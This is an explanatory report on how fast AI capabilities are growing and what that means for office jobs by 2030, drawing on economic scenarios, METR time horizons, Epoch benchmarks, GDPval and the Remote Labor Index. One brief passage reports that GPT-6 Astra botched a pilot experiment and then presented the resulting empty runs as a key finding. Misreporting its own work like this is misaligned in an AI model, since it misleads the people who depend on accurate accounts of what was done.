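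The productivity part of the model is close to Acemoglu's. The TFP gain is roughly labour's 60% share of income times *m* × *d* × *a*. In the modest scenario, that gives a gain of 0.7% by January 2030, about what Acemoglu allowed for a whole decade. His 4.6% of tasks is also close to the modest scenario's 4%. Anyone who thinks his forecast is too low because AI has improved since 2023 is in effect arguing for a higher *m* or *a*.

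### Three versions of January 2030

The scenarios lead to very different economies:

| Result in January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
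| Wage in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (normally 2.9%) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (normally 3.8%) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei warned about, at just over 10%. In the substantial scenario, AI performs nearly a fifth of cognitive work, yet overall unemployment stays under 5%. Unemployment is also concentrated in some occupations. Builders and electricians do very well in the extreme scenario because AI makes the economy richer without doing their work.

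Unemployment arises in this model because pay for cognitive work falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. At the going wage, firms want fewer cognitive workers, so they stop replacing people who leave and lay off others they no longer need. Those workers look for jobs in other occupations, but few are hired quickly. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year pay closes half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their wages would be 42% lower than without AI. With very rigid pay, 24% would be unemployed. Because these cases all assume the same AI, an unemployment forecast can be wrong by a factor of about nine even if its capability timeline is exactly right.

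The headline gap between the scenarios therefore reflects more than AI progress. The extreme scenario also assumes fast diffusion, no new tasks and much harder job switching. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the share of tasks that AI performs rises 7.5-fold, but the share of tasks that people lose, after subtracting new ones, rises 27-fold, from 1% to 27%.

### Changing capability or diffusion alone

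Korinek and colleagues didn't publish results in which only *m* or only *d* changes, but their equations allow the calculation. The simplest measure is how many cognitive jobs disappear, compared with an economy without AI, once workers have had time to move and pay is equal across the two groups:

jobs lost = 0.603 × [1 / (1 − *m* × *d* × *F*) − 1]

Here *F* is the net amount of labour that each AI-performed task frees up. It equals 1 − (new-task ratio × automation share) − (1 − automation share) × e^(−*a*/2). The term in square brackets is employment growth in other occupations. Multiplying it by 0.603 converts it into a loss of cognitive jobs, because the group of other occupations is 0.603 times the size of the cognitive group.

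In the extreme scenario, *F* is 0.93 and the loss is 23%. This is slightly more than the 21.5% fall in the published simulation, which counts the fall only from mid-2026 and ends while workers are still moving. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their extreme values.

| Change to the extreme scenario | *m* | *d* | Tasks AI performs | Cognitive jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
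| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30% | 23% |
| Substantial capability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 18% | 12% |
| Modest capability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 12% | 8% |
| Capability stays at its mid-2026 level | 0.14 | 0.60 | 8% | 5% |
| Substantial diffusion | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20% | 14% |
| Modest diffusion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10% | 6% |
| Diffusion stays at its mid-2026 level | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5% | 3% |

Across the scenarios, diffusion affects predicted job loss a little more than *m* does, but only because the assumed range for diffusion is wider. A 10% cut to either has the same effect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that AI would get "really, really good" but make its way into the economy more slowly. The row with extreme capability and modest diffusion is one way to quantify that view, and there the loss falls from 23% of cognitive jobs to 6%.

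Since only the product matters, very different kinds of AI can cause the same displacement. Suppose AI could affect only about half of cognitive work, as in the substantial scenario, but people used it on every possible occasion. Under the extreme scenario's other assumptions, AI would displace as many people as in that scenario. If AI could do all cognitive work but people used it on only one occasion in ten, only about 4% of cognitive jobs would disappear.

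Changing *m* alone understates the importance of the capability timeline, though. Better AI would presumably also raise the gain per task and do more tasks without help. Korinek and colleagues assume that technology, and not the employer's choice, determines whether AI automates a task or assists with it, so it seems fair to count the automation share as part of capability. That leaves diffusion and the new-task ratio as the rest of the economy's response:

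| | Modest diffusion and some new tasks | Fast diffusion and no new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | 0.8% of cognitive jobs lost | 4.4% |
| Extreme capability | 3.1% | 23% |

Assuming extreme capability multiplies predicted job loss by about four in the first column and about five in the second. But if firms adopt AI slowly and it keeps creating new work for people, the higher loss is still only 3% of cognitive jobs by 2030, spread over several years. Losses in this table reach double digits only when AI improves fast and the economy responds quickly and unfavourably.

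The table treats AI capability and the economy's response as independent, but they may not be. Firms can more easily adopt AI that works reliably by itself than AI that needs constant checking. More capable AI would also lower the new-task ratio if it could learn new kinds of work as quickly as people invent them. Both effects would make predicted job loss depend more on the timeline than the table shows.

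### Is the AI in the extreme scenario superhuman?

Korinek and colleagues' paper never assumes that AI outperforms the best people. An *m* of 0.50 means AI affects 80% of cognitive work, and a gain of 0.80 means a task costs a bit less than half as much as before. A firm could cut costs that much with AI no better than an ordinary employee, if the AI were cheap enough.

The number of jobs lost depends little on how much better or cheaper than people the AI is. In the extreme scenario, lowering the gain per task from 0.80 to 0.30 would reduce the loss of cognitive jobs only from 23.4% to 22.8%. Once AI does a task without a person, that person's work on it is gone, however small the gain. The size of the gain mainly determines how much richer everyone else becomes.

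Automation that saves little can therefore be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot. Korinek and colleagues give an example that combines the substantial scenario's values for *m*, *d* and *a* with the extreme scenario's job disruption and a limited supply of new capital. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income falls. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of the GDP gain.

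Anthropic's public explanation of the extreme scenario makes it sound more demanding than the equations do. Anthropic describes AI that is more productive than humans at "the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks" and does nearly all of them by itself, and adds that the scenario would probably require both recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) and fast adoption. That means AI at or above human level on most office tasks, which is still a weaker condition than TED-AI.

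Recursive self-improvement is one way AI might become this capable by January 2030, but the model would give the same unemployment if AI reached the same *m*, *d* and automation share through ordinary progress. Someone who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement can still reasonably doubt the date, because a rise from 0.14 to 0.50 in three and a half years is very large.

### What the public expects

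Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about capability, adoption, automation, productivity and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new job. For capability, people estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues convert to an *m* of 0.44, close to the extreme scenario. On the hardest task, making a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expect AI to succeed by 2030 and 40% say it never will. But the median respondent expects people to use AI for only 40% of what it can do, with automation making up about half of that use. Finding a new occupation would take about eight months, compared with three for a normal job search.

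For the 3,259 people who answered all five survey questions, running each person's answers through the model gives a median unemployment rate of 4.6% in 2030, the same as in the substantial scenario. Respondents did not forecast this rate themselves. Around 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

The capability figure depends heavily on which survey question is used. Cognitive workers also estimated what share of their working hours would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030, and their median answer was 27%. The eight-task question implies 71% for the same group. Using 27% would lower *m* to about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. People may be wrong about their own jobs, or eight well-known tasks may be a poor sample of office work. Either way, the survey is evidence of what people believe, so it can't settle how capable AI will be.

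### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues give the three scenarios no probabilities, but write that none can be ruled out today. The scenarios have the same *m* and *d* in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so a calm labour market now is consistent with any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, diffusion and productivity gains were rising.

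The model also leaves out slumps in demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) pointed out that it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other firms sell less and may lay off workers. This omission probably matters little in the modest scenario, but it could make the figures for both jobs and growth much too optimistic in the extreme one, where nearly 12% of workers are unemployed and GDP still grows by 15% a year.

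The scenarios also leave out robots. In every scenario, displaced office workers move into physical work, and wages there rise by a third in the extreme one. If AI advanced quickly enough to transform office work by 2030, it might also speed up robotics, which would leave fewer physical jobs for these workers. Korinek and colleagues give this as their main reason for stopping at 2030.

Other omissions could make the model overestimate job losses. Some of the economists who reviewed it questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. Those occupations could grow if lower prices raise demand enough, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. The model includes a demand response, but it assumes that when AI helps a worker do a task faster, a fixed share of the labour saved, about half, goes into doing more of that task. The share could be higher for products like software, where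 customers may want far more once the price falls.

Finally, the model doesn't let AI speed up its own development, which is central to the timeline for forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research. Research in the model makes the economy slightly more productive but doesn't make AI able to do more tasks, so any acceleration has to be built into the values chosen for *m*, *a* and the automation share. More than one reviewer argued that the economists might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

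## How fast are measured AI capabilities growing?

In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects rises from 14% in mid-2026 to 50% in January 2030. Whether that is realistic depends partly on how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure of this is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

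METR, an AI evaluation organisation, charts models' time horizons against their release dates. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and many people who share it online suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and its tasks come only from programming and AI research.

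### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight.
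2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. Where they had no timings, they estimated the length.
3. They ran each model about eight times on every task, and a program marked each run as a success or a failure.
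4. For each model, they fitted a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the number in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half.

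Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it is four to six times shorter. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 27-hour time horizon has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. Such a model would complete about 94% of one-hour tasks, 74% of eight-hour tasks and 17% of tasks that take a person a month.

These failures are spread unevenly across tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks the model always completed could safely hand those over long before the average success rate looked acceptable.

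The time horizon describes a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial reasoning, which takes people moments but which AI can fail at, while AI can quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time.

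### From one hour to 27 hours

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes by March 2025, when METR first published its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months over those six years. Kwa and colleagues later estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, and noted that progress since 2024 might be faster.

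Later measurements supported that suspicion. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

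METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become almost too easy for the models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths were estimates. Ajeya Cotra of METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range extends from no improvement over the model's predecessor to tasks that take a person more than a working week. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

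The new set includes tasks that take people far longer, which should make strong models easier to tell apart. But changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though many of the tasks stayed the same. Estimates for GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The March 2025 and November 2026 figures are therefore not strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they rose from one hour to 27 in 20 months, doubling about every 4.2 months, which is somewhat slower than every 3.6 months.

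The speed of growth is nevertheless better established than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were less stable. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

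Forecasts made from the trend have been fairly accurate so far. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought she had been much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although that forecast was for the older, easier tasks.

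### Tasks that call for judgement

A program can quickly check whether code works, so AI companies can easily measure a model's coding ability and improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives a reward for correct answers. Much office work is harder to check. A manager can verify the sums in a junior analyst's spreadsheet in minutes, but may need months to find out whether the analyst compared the right companies.

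Kinniment and colleagues therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

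The models are improving at this work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The verdict that no design was useful can still hold, because a design can be competent without being one that an expert would want to use.

Two ratings a year apart are too few to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. So there is good data on the kind of work where AI has improved fastest, but very little on judgement, which experienced office staff use constantly. Slow progress on judgement would protect their jobs more than those of their junior colleagues.

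### What happens if the trend continues?

Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon has to double 2.6 times to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and 6.2 times to reach a year (about 2,000 hours). The table shows when it would reach each length if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months from November 2026 or returned to seven months. The last two rows assume that the 80% horizon is still five times shorter, which adds 2.3 doublings.

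| Length of task | Success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One work-year | 50% | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| One work-month | 80% | 5.0 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One work-year | 80% | 8.5 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from their data that AI would reach a time horizon of one work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Progress has since been fast enough that AI would reach that level at the early end of their range even if progress slowed to its old pace.

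An error in the starting level affects the dates less than the choice of doubling time does. If the true time horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the dates in the 3.6-month column become only about four months later. Switching between the two doubling times moves the work-year date by almost two years. The doubling time could shorten further if AI speeds up its own development, which METR investigated at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

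These dates are not forecasts of superhuman AI, even in software, because METR compares models with competent professionals rather than the best people in the field. A model with a one-year time horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled contractor a year. It would be very useful and a serious threat to many programming jobs, but a company might still depend on its best engineers.

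Unlike employees, the contractors have also never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio applied to longer tasks, the 27 hours would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours of work by an established employee. The ratio is probably smaller for a task that lasts weeks, because a newcomer has time to learn. Still, a work-month on METR's scale is likely to represent much less work than an experienced employee does in a month.

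METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined tasks outside software, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's time horizon for some office task were a hundred times shorter than for software, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the current pace and nearly four at the old one. A forecast that AI will transform all office work by 2030 could accommodate a two-year lag, but a four-year lag would be a problem. This calculation assumes that AI improves as quickly at the office task as it does at software, which may be false where answers are hard to check.

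Critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy. The tasks have clear instructions and a clear definition of success, while real assignments are often vague and depend on other people. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but had improved at about the same rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. However, a program could mark even the messiest tasks in the set, and METR has since found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

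In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is much wider than this. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

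Part of that gap comes from Naam's method. He converted general benchmark scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes. METR's later figure of 27 hours was at 50% success, which suggests closer to five or six hours at 80%, still more than twenty times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may arise because employees give AI tasks that nobody could complete as described, which lowers its success rate at every task length. But a manager deciding whether to replace someone would care about results on those tasks, so the companies' figures are probably the better guide to what AI can do in a job today.

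Slower growth on real work would be a bigger problem for fast forecasts than a lower level of capability. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish whether growth is slower. If the pattern continued for another year, though, the left-hand dates in the table would be a poor guide to when AI could take over office work.

### Other measures of progress

Time horizons depend on one organisation's collection of tasks, so it helps to compare them with measures built differently. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks stop being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and combining them lets researchers compare models released years apart.

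The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found a rise of only 6 points a year among models without this ability. The best score went from 137 in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, the record would have been about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of that pace. Fable 5's score was uncertain by about three points either way, so the exact lead is uncertain too.

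The index therefore supports METR's finding that progress became faster after 2024, but it doesn't show that AI improved equally fast at every kind of work. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. It found none on a test that gives models no access to outside tools, though that test's record was too short to rule out acceleration.

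In all these trends, whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line while the time horizon has grown exponentially, though both cover many of the same models. Neither scale has a natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 on the index may be a larger or smaller gain in ability than a rise from 160 to 170.

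The time horizon has an easily understood unit, but an extra hour doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks were for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for models. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

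The easy stretch could explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, whose time horizon of about three and a half minutes put it near the start of that stretch. It can't explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, because those models were already past the easy stretch. Outside it, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time.

The most useful scale for job forecasts would be the share of paid work that AI can do, and neither measure converts directly into it. Another doubling might make AI reliable enough to handle most of an insurance clerk's claims, or it might change very little because the remaining obstacle is the phone calls the clerk has to make.

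ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the job, using interactive puzzles whose rules players have to discover by trying things out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Claude Fable 5.2's score as 79%.

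A weakness that seemed fundamental in spring had largely gone by autumn, which counts against forecasts that assume AI in 2030 will have today's limits. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores also shows how much performance depends on the software around a model. A firm that connects the best AI badly to its systems may get much less out of it than the benchmark suggests, at least until someone adapts it.

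AI also has to be cheap enough to replace people. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the cost had fallen 750-fold, to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, so prices have fallen much faster for some abilities than for others.

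At the average rate of price decline, an AI that costs as much as a worker for some task this year would cost about 8% as much next year, so high prices are unlikely to protect many jobs for long once AI can do the work. But the estimate is for a fixed level of ability, and a firm that always wants the newest model may not see its bills fall. It also excludes the wages of people who check the AI's work. If checking takes a lawyer an hour, only more reliable AI would reduce that cost.

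### Superhuman performance in mathematics

AI has advanced far in mathematics, a field where answers can be checked. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of the year, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored higher. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

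AI has also solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

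This is superhuman performance at solving well-defined problems in mathematics, whoever deserves the credit for the idea. If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 work-years. But METR's time horizon can't measure this performance, because it requires an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, and no person had ever solved the problem.

The same AI can still be poor at other parts of a mathematician's work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want. A proof checker can confirm that every step of an argument is valid, but there is no such check for deciding which question deserves the next year of work or explaining to students why the answer matters. Most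 office jobs involve far more of that kind of work than anything resembling a proof.

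## How much paid work can current AI complete?

Most paid work ends in something that a customer or manager has to accept, such as a budget, a floor plan or a diagnosis. Several organisations have tested AI on such work since 2025, with very different results. In an OpenAI test, a model released in December 2025 did at least as well as experienced professionals in 71% of comparisons. In a test of freelance projects, the best AI as of July 2026 produced acceptable work 16% of the time. The two tests use different tasks and standards, and neither covers a whole job.

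### Single tasks from 44 occupations

To build OpenAI's *GDPval* test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay, leaving out any in which fewer than 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

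Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take several weeks.

Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what made them. A comparison takes over an hour, so Patwardhan and colleagues compared work on only 220 of the tasks. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties the human's. Since ties count in the AI's favour, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would score a little over 50%.

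The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. AIgazine reports scores of 38.8% for OpenAI's own GPT-5 and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in OpenAI's internal evaluation, according to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). Those scores are a year old, and today's models are presumably better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards".

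The scores are approximate. Two professionals comparing the same work agreed on the winner only 71% of the time. The graders could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally gave its name.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder test, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI developed together. The test contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that 358 freelancers supplied the projects, which were worth $144,000 in total. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

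The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the complete project. In one project, the client supplies a recorded voice-over and asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, so an almost finished advertisement counts as a failure.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best AI passed on 2.5% of projects, or 6 out of 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, which is 38 projects, as Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (Some articles give 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covers 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.)

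Some of the increase came from a better set-up. In the newer tests, each AI had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its work until it improved. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the other models' budget, because it costs more to run. But Opus 4.8 had the same tools and scored about half as much as Fable 5, so the model itself probably made a large difference.

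The budget also puts a limit on the cost. Even if Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950. The freelancers' work was worth $600 per project on average. Most runs finished within the budget, so the true cost was lower, and AI prices are falling fast. High cost is therefore a weak reason to expect freelancers to keep this work. (What has happened to their pay and to demand for them is a separate matter.)

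A sixfold rise in about eight months is very fast. Another sixfold rise would bring the score to about 100%, so growth will have to slow. The remaining projects are also probably harder. Still, anyone who assumes that AI in 2030 will fail most of these projects has to explain why progress would stall soon. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, so the 15.8% score is probably out of date.

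### The daily work of a research group

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks, from designing a graphic to planning an experiment, with one try per task and no human help. The models received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. An AI would have to meet all of them before Epoch could hand over the task. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding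 about the models.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgement, which is similar to what METR found. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch had partly automated it. The remaining tasks are therefore a little harder than Epoch's actual work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees.

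Epoch's test is the closest of these to the junior office work in Amodei's forecast, but it covers only one small organisation with unusually analytical work. An AI could fail at designing Epoch's experiments and still be good enough to prepare invoices or summarise contracts.

### Diagnosis

AI has done far better than physicians at diagnosis, an important medical task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* on October 22, in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

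The result on emergency cases is more relevant to jobs, because a generalist would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist. For the same reason, the study doesn't establish that the AI is superhuman at diagnosis, meaning better than the best specialists. Real patients may also answer questions less clearly than simulated ones, because they are frightened, confused or too embarrassed to mention a symptom. And since diagnosis is only part of a physician's work, a hospital that used the system for every patient would still need people to examine and treat them.

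### Why do the scores differ so much?

| Test | What the AI has to do | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One task, with the background supplied | At least as good as a professional's work | 74% of comparisons, December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | A client would accept it | 16% of projects, July 2026 |
| Epoch's own tasks | Regular office work, with a new employee's background | Meets every criterion for staff | No model reliably met it, October and November 2026 |
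| Microsoft's study | Diagnose simulated patients | Correct diagnosis | 80–83% of cases, October 2026 |

One reason is how much the AI has to find out for itself. GDPval's requests contain everything the worker needs to know, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. Employees often have to work out what their manager wants before they can start, which can be difficult even for a very capable AI. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble telling what the user wants.

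In the tests, the AI also submits its work only once, whereas a real client might look at a first draft and ask for a warmer colour or a shorter introduction. This makes the work easier in one way, because the AI never has to deal with a changed brief. But the AI also gets no comments that would help it fix a near miss, so its score may understate what it could do with a little supervision.

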